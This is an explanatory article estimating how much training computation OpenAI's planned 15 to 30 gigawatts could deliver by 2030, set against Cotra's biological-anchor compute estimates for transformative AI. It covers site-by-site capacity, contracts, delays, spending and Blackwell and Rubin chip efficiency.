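# Whether OpenAI's planned gigawatts match compute estimates for transformative AI

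## What is being compared?

In April 2026, OpenAI told its investors that it expects to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, and the AI industry describes the size of its data centers by how much power they can draw at any one moment. Thirty gigawatts would supply more than 22 million US households, according to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*.

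A separate body of research, older than the plan, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. A biological anchor is a quantity of computation taken from nature, such as the amount a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Cotra used several to guess how much an AI system would need. Forecasters who expect transformative AI before about 2030 generally assume that it needs much less than she estimated.

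OpenAI's plan gives the power, in gigawatts, for a whole fleet of machines that do many things at once, while the estimates give the number of arithmetic operations needed to train one model. Comparing them takes a few conversion steps, and most disagreements about the result come from those steps.

### Counting computation

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. During training, chips run data through the network and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers that have a fractional part. One such operation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, which differs from FLOP as kilometres per hour differs from kilometres.

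AI companies use broadly the same chips for many small experimental runs, for the final training run that produces a released model, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests or do work. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware and computation behind AI, estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure covers all three uses, so a company's total capacity is only an upper limit on its largest training run, which probably uses considerably less.

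In FLOP counts, 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 2e28 is three orders of magnitude above 2e25. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful point of comparison, and the table *Compute-intensive models* puts its training at 2.1e25 FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6e26 FLOP, some 22 times as much as GPT-4, and was the first model above 1e26 in Epoch AI's dataset.

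Many of these figures are outside estimates, and some are rough. For example, Epoch AI estimated 1.6e25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus by working backwards from benchmark scores. Given that uncertainty, the difference from GPT-4's 2.1e25 is too small to be meaningful. The gaps that matter here are an order of magnitude or more.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure them against a reference chip, Nvidia's H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 at peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, or roughly 2e15 FLOP/s, with 8-bit numbers (FP8). Chips typically run about half as fast with 16-bit numbers (FP16). Epoch AI uses FP8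 speeds because it understands that the major labs now train widely in 8-bit formats, whereas Lee used FP16 speeds to match the conditions of GPT-4's training. Both choices are reasonable, but a comparison that mixes them will be off by a factor of about two.

An invented example shows how a cluster turns into a number of FLOP. Suppose a company puts 100,000 H100s on one run for 100 days:

100,000 chips × 1.979e15 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7e27 FLOP

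No real run achieves this, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and estimates of large runs usually assume 30 to 40 percent. At 35 percent, the example comes to about 6e26 FLOP, or 28 times GPT-4's training compute.

The number of chips can be estimated from electrical power, because each chip, together with its share of the server, draws a roughly known number of watts. Some of the electricity entering a data center goes to cooling and losses, and only the rest, called IT power, reaches the computers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats OpenAI's published gigawatts as most likely IT power. If they describe whole facilities instead, the computers get less power by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. That difference matters for a careful estimate of the number of chips, but it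 is small compared with the uncertainties in estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI.

### The target

Cotra defines transformative AI by its effects. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she described it as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolutions, enough to make economic growth ten times faster. The economy now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is a little under 3 percent growth a year. Under her definition it would double every two and a half years, or grow about 32 percent a year. Cotra told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves open what the software looks like inside, because she and her colleagues wanted to point at the thing they cared about without first settling whether it would be a single program or whether it could love.

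An effect on growth has no FLOP count, though, so Cotra estimated a training requirement, the number of FLOP needed to train a single model that would bring about the change if people ran many copies of it everywhere. Her reference point was a virtual worker that can do what a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought such a worker would be sufficient, and that a model somewhat less capable overall might be too.

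Cotra told Filan that this stand-in could mislead in either direction. Many specialised models might together transform the economy before any one model could, or a shortage of data or suitable training environments might delay transformative AI until long after the computation became affordable. She considered both problems smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate itself, whose answers span about 22 orders of magnitude.

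Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Such a system could exist inside the company that built it for some time before it affected any growth statistic. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

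Estimates can vary widely depending on the target. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires that people put the machines to use, the median date was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap comes from how the survey framed its questions, but the gap is large enough that we shouldn't assume any two forecasts have the same target.

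AI that automates AI research is a narrower category still, covering systems that would do all or nearly all of the work of developing better AI. Forecasters care about it because it could speed up everything that follows. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, writes about a broader version that automates essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. A system that only does AI research may need less training than one that can do most jobs, though good research may draw on the same general abilities as other work. A FLOP figure for automating AI research is an estimate of a different quantity from Cotra's, so a low figure for one doesn't refute a high figure for the other.

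Cotra's target falls between these terms. She defines transformative AI by its effect on growth, but she estimates the compute needed to train a model with capabilities close to AGI, and possibly a little short of it. Her estimate is therefore easier to compare with estimates for AGI than her definition alone would suggest.

### Why the year of the algorithms matters

The amount of computation needed to train a model depends on the date, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and dealt with later improvements separately. Comparing a 2030 training run with her estimates therefore requires multiplying the run's FLOP by the algorithmic progress made since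 2020. The result is the run's size in 2020-algorithm FLOP, the amount of computation that would have produced an equally good model with 2020 methods.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the requirement is 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a company carries out a run of 1e28 FLOP in 2030. The run looks ten times too small. But suppose also that better algorithms halve the necessary computation every two and a half years, the middle of the range Cotra considered, which Epoch AI gives as a doubling of efficiency every two to three years. After four halvings, the same performance in 2030 takes one-sixteenth of the computation. The run is therefore equivalent to 16 × 1e28 = 1.6e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which exceeds the requirement. Dividing the requirement by 16 instead gives 6.25e27 FLOP with 2030 algorithms, which the run also exceeds.

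The speed of progress does a lot of work in this sum, as the same run shows under different assumptions:

| Time for the necessary FLOP to halve | Progress from 2020 to 2030 | The 1e28 run in 2020-algorithm FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 times | 1e29 |
| 2.5 years | 16 times | 1.6e29 |
| 2 years | 32 times | 3.2e29 |
| 1 year | 1,024 times | 1e31 |

The run is a hundred times larger, in 2020 terms, if the compute requirement halves every year rather than every three years. The yearly halving in the last row is plausible. Epoch AI notes that the study Cotra mainly relied on found a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2018. That is well above the pace she assumed for the future. Sarma and colleagues also report that algorithmic efficiency has improved faster than expected since 2020.

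I would not lean too hard on the conversion all the same.

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress only at levels of performance that some model has already reached, and no model in 2020 was transformative. Gains on image recognition or text prediction may carry over only partly to transformative AI. Cotra allowed for something like this by capping the total progress possible, with a different cap for each anchor.

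### The argument from the buildout

Companies commit to computing capacity years before they use it. If someone could soon train transformative AI on far less computation than a 2030 fleet could supply, the later capacity seems unnecessary. So OpenAI's plan may reflect a belief that transformative AI needs much more computation than forecasts of its early arrival assume.

The first step is well supported. OpenAI announced Stargate, its data center programme, in January 2025 with the goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. It had signed contracts for that amount by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). It has also promised the cloud company Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, as Capacity's *OpenAI’s IPO is the largest compute procurement vehicle in corporate history* reports. OpenAI pays most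 of that money as the capacity arrives, but a commitment of this size is still hard to get out of.

Inferring beliefs from spending is less reliable. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as evidence because, they say, it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". But it is less clear what those actors are betting on, because chips that can train a model can also run it for paying customers.

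How much needs explaining depends on how the largest training run that 30 gigawatts could support compares with the training requirement. The run might fall short, even after conversion to 2020-algorithm FLOP. Anyone who accepted the requirement would then have to explain the plan by inference revenue or by further growth after 2030. If the run came within about an order of magnitude of the requirement, the plan would look roughly sized for training transformative AI, which would fit well with the belief attributed to OpenAI in the argument. If the run exceeded the requirement by several orders of magnitude, the plan would be puzzling, because a company that trusted such a low requirement could expect to train transformative AI years earlier on a small part of the fleet.

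The same run can give any of these results, depending on whose requirement one uses. The size of the run is also uncertain, but by far less than the 22 orders of magnitude that Cotra's estimate covers. A 2030 run could therefore far exceed the low end of her range and still fall far short of the high end. The informative figure is the share of the range that lies below the run's size.

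## How many gigawatts does OpenAI plan to have by 2030?

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they look sound. Epoch AI estimated the company's chip count from the 2025 figure and from its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for that year, and the two estimates nearly matched. Other companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud provider CoreWeave, own almost all of this hardware and rent it to OpenAI. The figures probably exclude the machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could raise the total by up to a quarter.

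In its April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI said it expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, as Quartz reports, which points to 2027, and 30 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI had an incentive to count generously, because it was using the memo to argue that it had more computing power than its rival Anthropic while both companies were moving towards a stock market listing.

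Thirty gigawatts is about 16 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of 74 percent a year. OpenAI has been growing much faster than that, and if it kept tripling every year, it would pass 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The hard part is the absolute amount, because at 74 percent a year OpenAI would add nearly 13 gigawatts in 2030 alone, more than six times its total at the end of 2025.

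### How much of the 30 gigawatts OpenAI had found

OpenAI told investors in the memo that it had identified over 8 gigawatts. Kim, citing an unnamed source in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that the company had "line of sight" on another 14. Together these account for about 22 of the 30 gigawatts, with no stated origin for the other 8. "Line of sight" has no fixed meaning and is surely weaker than a signed contract.

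The 8 gigawatts seem to be progress towards Stargate's older goal of 10 gigawatts by 2029. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* describes a chart in which OpenAI put the two figures side by side. Three weeks after the memo, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed 10 gigawatts and had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. That total counts capacity under agreement. Only one Stargate site in the United States was running at the time, at well under a gigawatt.

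OpenAI's publicly stated figure for 2030 has not changed since April, but doubts have surfaced about 2027. On November 4, the day after the US midterm elections, OpenAI executives discussed revising their capacity expectations for 2027, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Candidates who favour restrictions on new data centers had won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has large projects. The company has announced no cuts or postponements. Two days after that discussion, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could continue the expansion and still expect delays.

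### The sites

The best public inventory is Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which covers seven US sites and draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. It lists facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI also estimates IT power for five of the sites on separate pages: *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*. Facility power at these sites is about 1.43 times IT power. The table estimates IT power for New Mexico, Lordstown and Georgia from that ratio, so those three entries are rough.

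| Site | Facility power (GW) | IT power (GW) | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 0.8 | Running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | 1.4 | August 2027 to November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | about 1.5 | Complete in late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | 1.0 | Complete in late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 0.9 | Complete in late 2028 |
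| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | 0.9 | Complete in late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | about 0.2 at most | No date |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | about 10 | about 8 | 2028 to 2032 |
| Project Camellia, Georgia | 3.2 | about 2.2 | 2028 to 2032 |

Abilene is the only one of these that OpenAI already uses. At 824 megawatts of IT power, it is the third-largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, behind one in Memphis and one in Indiana. OpenAI's plan for 2030 is equivalent to about 36 data centers the size of Abilene.

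The Shackelford County site, for example, is planned to have ten buildings of 140 megawatts each. Epoch AI estimates when each building will start work by taking the completion date the developer filed with the state and adding six months for installing and testing equipment. By this estimate, the first building starts in August 2027, three are running by the end of that year, and the tenth starts in November 2028.

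The two largest recent additions are further off. For one of them, OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of IT power at PORTS-Pike, a campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own it. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, largely over existing power lines. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction runs through 2032. The whole project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

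Project Camellia, near Savannah, is at an earlier stage. OpenAI said in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) that it was contracting for 3.2 gigawatts from the utility Georgia Power, in phases between 2028 and 2032. The design, financing and phasing were still undecided. According to Radar Digital, Georgia Power will be able to cut the supply by up to 1,000 megawatts, nearly a third of the total, when demand is high.

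These dates make the 2027 milestone look very ambitious. The 2025 fleet, Abilene, and the first three Shackelford buildings total about 3 gigawatts, and Milam County may add some more. Unless OpenAI is also counting contracted capacity that is not yet in use, reaching even 10 gigawatts in 2027 would require it to rent most of the difference in data centers that neither it nor its suppliers have named.

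### Why the announcements cannot be added up

OpenAI has also signed agreements with chip makers and cloud companies, and many of these come with a figure in gigawatts:

| Partner | Amount | What OpenAI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 GW (September 2025) | Nvidia systems, the first due in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | Chips of OpenAI's own design, 1.3 GW of them in fiscal 2027 |
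| Oracle | 6 GW | Data center capacity, mostly still in development |
| Amazon | $138 billion over eight years | Cloud services, including 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips |
| Microsoft | $250 billion, no timetable | Cloud services |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | Capacity for inference |
| TensorWave | 0.46 GW over six years | AMD chips in a cloud company's data centers |

The Nvidia terms come from Nvidia and OpenAI's joint announcement, published by OpenAI. The Broadcom total and the Cerebras deal come from Converge Digest, and the AMD capacity comes from Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). The Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft figures and Broadcom's first deliveries come from a September 2026 article in Chinese, 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*.

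The gigawatts in this table, plus 10 from Stargate, 8 from PORTS-Pike and 3.2 from Project Camellia, add up to about 50, but OpenAI says it is planning 30. Fortune (2025) did a similar sum in September 2025, listing the new Nvidia deal's 10 gigawatts alongside 17 gigawatts of other projects "already in motion". OpenAI finished that year with 1.9 gigawatts running.

Most of the excess is double counting. A chip has to sit in a building, so a deal for chips and a deal for a site can cover the same power. For example, PORTS-Pike will hold only Nvidia hardware, so its 8 gigawatts presumably also count towards what OpenAI has agreed to take from Nvidia. Oracle owns or will own the hardware at five of the Stargate sites (Abilene, Shackelford County, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan). Their IT power adds up to 5.6 gigawatts, which is so close to the 6 gigawatts in the Oracle contract that both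 figures almost certainly refer to the same machines.

Some figures also measure different things. OpenAI gives PORTS-Pike as 8 gigawatts of IT power, while *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 10, most likely for the whole facility. Sources give at least three sizes for the New Mexico site, all of which may be correct. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* listed it at up to 1.5 gigawatts in late 2025, Epoch AI puts its facility power at 2.2, and the developer plans to install 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells to supply it.

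If PORTS-Pike grows at an even pace after its first 800 megawatts, about 4.4 of its 8 gigawatts will be running at the end of 2030. On the same assumption, Project Camellia would have about 60 percent of its power by then. About 4.5 gigawatts of IT power from the two sites would therefore come too late for the 2030 target.

Agreements can also shrink. Nvidia's September 2025 letter of intent included an investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI, to be made as the chips were installed. By early 2026 this had become a $30 billion shareholding, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). A February headline in Converge Digest gave OpenAI's secured Nvidia capacity as 5 gigawatts, half the original figure.

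### Delays and withdrawals

Abilene has had more time to run into problems than OpenAI's other sites. The developer, Crusoe, finished the first two of the site's eight buildings in a year, faster than any other project measured in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Faults in the power and cooling equipment then took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. The third and fourth buildings, due in March 2026, were still not running in June. OpenAI had meanwhile dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts, choosing to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjoining 900 megawatts. Even so, the delays amounted to months, and Epoch AI listed Abilene as operational at its full planned size by November 1.

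New Mexico could be worse, because the developer there wants to generate its own electricity from natural gas, and in March the state's Land Office blocked the pipeline that would have delivered the gas. Environmental groups are also trying to slow the federal permit process, which Cleanview thinks could delay the project by years. A delay that long would put about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in doubt.

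Local politics matters at other sites too. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents oppose the Michigan site. In July, New York's governor signed an order aimed at a one-year moratorium on new data centers by large technology companies (Axios, *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*). OpenAI has no listed site in New York, but the order shows how far a state may go. In response to the midterms, OpenAI made new commitments to the communities around its data centers, including paying the full cost of energy and infrastructure at campuses it owns and operates (ABC News, *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections*, 2026).

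Financing is another limit. Nvidia is backing the land, power and buildings at PORTS-Pike under what Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, describes as a restructured guarantee, but only for the first 4.25 gigawatts. The remaining half of the campus has no such backing yet. OpenAI is not the only company falling behind. Futurism, citing Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron, reports that developers have delayed or cancelled roughly half the data centers due to open in the United States.

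### What OpenAI expects to spend

OpenAI's spending projections, by contrast, have risen. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030. By July the projection was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. The increase came from new agreements with cloud suppliers and from OpenAI's effort to build more of its own data centers after Stargate ran into trouble, according to 东方财富网's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. A company presentation from July puts the figure at about $856 billion, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this covers "computing power and infrastructure" and may include items that the February figure left out.

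A higher budget does not necessarily mean more gigawatts. OpenAI already had its 30-gigawatt target in April, when the projection was still $600 billion, and building has turned out to be expensive. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants but not the chips. That is about twice the usual price for a building connected to the grid.

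A rough calculation shows what size of fleet the budget would suit. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.1 gigawatts over 2025, assuming steady growth, so its $16.3 billion cloud bill works out at a little over $14 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price:

- steady growth to 30 gigawatts at the end of 2030 would cost about $730 billion over the five years;
- steady growth to 15 gigawatts would cost about $460 billion;
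- reaching 11 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and then 30 at the end of 2030 would cost about $970 billion.

The price per gigawatt could easily change by a third in either direction, and owning data centers instead of renting them would bring costs forward. Still, $750 billion is about what a company would budget if it planned to reach 30 gigawatts and expected most of the growth to come late. That budget is hard to reconcile with 10 or more gigawatts in 2027.

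### Two cases for 2030

The comparisons with training requirements use two cases for the end of 2030. In the first, OpenAI meets its plan and has 30 gigawatts of IT power. In the second, it gets halfway, to 15 gigawatts. The end of 2030 is the more lenient reading of the target, since "by 2030" could also mean the start of that year.

Fifteen gigawatts may sound like a pessimistic figure, but it is slightly more than OpenAI would have if every site with a published date opened on time:

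| Source of capacity | IT power at the end of 2030 (GW) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.9 | Running |
| Stargate sites, capacity added since 2025 | 6.3 | Abilene running, the rest under construction |
| PORTS-Pike, growing evenly after 2028 | 4.4 | Needs permits, power plants and financing |
| Project Camellia, growing evenly from 2028 | 1.3 | Design and financing open |
| Total | 13.9 | |

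The second row leaves out Lordstown, which has no date, and the two Abilene buildings already in the 2025 fleet. The table also assumes that OpenAI keeps renting all the capacity it had in 2025, some of which will be old by 2030.

Only the first two rows, about 8 gigawatts, are already running or under construction, so the 15-gigawatt case needs about 7 more from projects that are still only planned. OpenAI also has contracts with Amazon, Cerebras, TensorWave and others that may be for capacity at other sites, which would bring the total to about 17 gigawatts. Microsoft may supply more under a commitment whose size in gigawatts has not been published. This extra capacity would give the 15-gigawatt case some room for delays.

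To reach 30 gigawatts, OpenAI would need at least 13 more from sources it has not publicly described in enough detail to count. In April it reportedly had "line of sight" on a similar amount, 14 gigawatts, but some of that has probably since become PORTS-Pike and Project Camellia. OpenAI has time to find the rest, since Crusoe built its first two halls in a year. However, most of the Stargate sites with a completion date take about three years from the start of construction to full operation. At that pace, OpenAI would have to start building most of the missing capacity by about the end of 2027.

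If the 30 gigawatts are facility power, about 21 would reach the computers at the Stargate sites' ratio, which falls between the two cases.

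## How much computation does a gigawatt deliver?

One formula turns the 30 and 15 gigawatts of the two cases into computing speed:

useful FLOP/s = (IT power ÷ power per rack) × chips per rack × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

NVIDIA now sells its fastest chips in racks, which are cabinets of 72 chips wired together closely enough to work as one machine. Dividing the available power by the power one rack needs gives the number of racks. The other terms convert racks into chips, chips into peak speed, and peak speed into the speed a real training run gets. Multiplying that speed by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days gives FLOP.

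Power per rack is hard to estimate because IT power also feeds network switches and storage outside the racks. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for this equipment, with a 90 percent range of 0 to 35 percent. The calculations below use 14 percent and a utilisation of 40 percent, the top of the usual range. At 30 percent utilisation, every result would be a quarter lower.

### One gigawatt of Blackwell

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation supplied most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025. According to *Hardware*, NVIDIA's guide to its systems, a Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts. Epoch AI uses 1,833 watts per chip, or 132 kilowatts per rack. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) give a range of 120 to 140 kilowatts in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

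NVIDIA lists a speed of 720 petaFLOP/s per rack in FP8 (a petaFLOP/s is 1e15 FLOP/s), but this figure assumes that half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Chu and colleagues report that programmers largely ignored this feature because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate. Without skipping zeros, the rack does 360 petaFLOP/s, or 5e15 FLOP/s per chip.

For one gigawatt of IT power, the calculation goes:

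- 132 kW × 1.14 ≈ 150 kW of IT power per rack
- 1 GW ÷ 150 kW ≈ 6,650 racks, or about 478,000 chips
- 478,000 chips × 5e15 FLOP/s ≈ 2.4e21 FLOP/s at peak, in FP8
- 2.4e21 FLOP/s × 40% ≈ 9.6e20 useful FLOP/s
- 9.6e20 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.3e27 FLOP in 100 days

That is about 400 times GPT-4's training compute. The total would be 9.4e27 if equipment outside the racks needed no extra power, and 7e27 if it needed 35 percent more. The newer version of the rack, the GB300, gives a similar total of 7.8e27, because it draws slightly more power and, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, has the same FP8 speed. Its improvements are in memory and in 4-bit arithmetic (FP4), which is mainly useful for inference.

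### One gigawatt of Rubin

Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and its racks are now in full production. NVIDIA rates each chip at 17.5e15 FLOP/s in FP8, this time without assuming any zeros, which is three and a half times Blackwell's speed. A Rubin rack also holds 72 chips but needs much more power, 227 kilowatts at the highest power setting according to NVIDIA.

- 227 kW × 1.14 ≈ 259 kW of IT power per rack
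- 1 GW ÷ 259 kW ≈ 3,860 racks, or about 278,000 chips
- 278,000 chips × 17.5e15 FLOP/s ≈ 4.9e21 FLOP/s at peak, in FP8
- 4.9e21 FLOP/s × 40% ≈ 1.9e21 useful FLOP/s
- 1.9e21 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7e28 FLOP in 100 days

A gigawatt of Rubin therefore does about twice as much computation as a gigawatt of Blackwell. NVIDIA projects a similar gain for training. It expects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in one month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips. Each Rubin chip draws about 1.7 times the power, so the power needed would fall by a factor of 2.3. The slightly lower figure from the formula seems safer, because this is a manufacturer's projection for a job that suits its new product.

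Operators may get a little more computation from a gigawatt by running the chips more slowly. Chu and colleagues report that the highest power setting raises a rack's draw by 20 percent over the standard efficient setting but improves performance by much less. Even if the efficient setting did not slow the chips, a gigawatt would deliver only 2e28.

The doubling also depends on the number format. In FP16, a Rubin chip performs 4e15 FLOP/s, 1.6 times Blackwell's 2.5e15, but its power use rises by more than that. Over 100 days, a gigawatt of Rubin therefore delivers about 3.8e27 FLOP in FP16, slightly less than the 4.1e27 from a gigawatt of Blackwell. NVIDIA widened the chip's arithmetic units only for the 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which Chu and colleagues interpret as a bet that most AI work will move to those formats.

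That bet looks reasonable because the major labs already train widely in FP8. The FP8 figures are the right ones to use, but they count an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. If a future training method needs the extra precision, most of Rubin's advantage disappears.

### Chips after Rubin

NVIDIA plans to follow Rubin with a larger version called Rubin Ultra. As announced in 2025, a rack would draw 600 kilowatts and reach 5e18 FLOP/s in FP8 training, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. The same method gives 2.5e28 FLOP per gigawatt in 100 days, 1.5 times the figure for Rubin.

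That number may not hold. In June 2026, Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* reported that NVIDIA had dropped the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies per chip because of assembly problems. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each Blackwell or Rubin chip combines two. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis's finding that the rack designed for the four-die Rubin Ultra had also been delayed. NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact, but didn't say which version it meant.

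The 2025 announcement scheduled the next generation, Feynman, for a year after Rubin Ultra. Any figure for it has to be extrapolated from a trend. The *Compute Forecast* in *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast published in 2025, projects that the data center power needed per H100-equivalent will fall from 1.3 kilowatts to 550 watts over the five years it covers, an improvement of about 24 percent a year. If that pace continued for four years after Rubin, a new chip in 2030 would deliver about 4e28 FLOP per gigawatt. With no progress after Rubin, the figure would stay at 1.7e28. The actual figure will probably be between the two, and a delay of a year or so to each generation would push it towards the lower end.

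OpenAI's whole fleet will be less efficient than its newest chips, because the company mostly rents on long contracts and its chips stay in use for years. As a hypothetical example, if the 30 gigawatts of 2030 consisted of 2 gigawatts from 2025, 8 of newer Blackwell, 10 of Rubin and 10 of Rubin Ultra at its announced speed, the average would be about 1.7e28 per gigawatt, the same as for Rubin alone. Rubin's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for the whole fleet, though a training run at the newest site could get more computation per gigawatt.

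Some of that fleet will be Broadcom and Trainium chips instead of NVIDIA's. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2, the version Amazon had deployed widely by early 2026, supplies about 754,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. OpenAI's mix of NVIDIA chips at the end of 2025 supplied about 945,000. Later Trainium chips should narrow or close that gap, but there is no strong reason to expect the other suppliers to raise the average much.

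### A check against OpenAI's 2025 fleet

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses a figure of 1.9 gigawatts to estimate that OpenAI's fleet had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of computing power in FP8 at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI's model implies that OpenAI had about three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells. Each older chip needs about 1,450 watts of IT power. Each Blackwell needs about 2,090 watts and provides as much computation as about 2.5 H100s. For this mix, the formula gives 945,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, or 1.8 million for the fleet, which is within 4 percent of the published estimate.

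Most of these inputs are Epoch AI's own, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic more than the assumptions. Epoch AI's separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill is better evidence, because neither method depends on the other's main input. That estimate was 1.64 million, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. Both methods use the chips' rated peak speeds, so they don't test the 40 percent utilisation.

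Much of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about what OpenAI meant by "1.9 gigawatts". Epoch AI gives a 10 percent chance that the figure was the power of whole facilities rather than IT power alone, which would put the fleet at little more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers that total surprisingly low, which is one reason it favours IT power. The model also allows for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for the delay between NVIDIA selling a chip and OpenAI being able to use it. A longer delay means fewer Blackwells in the 2025 fleet and so less computing power.

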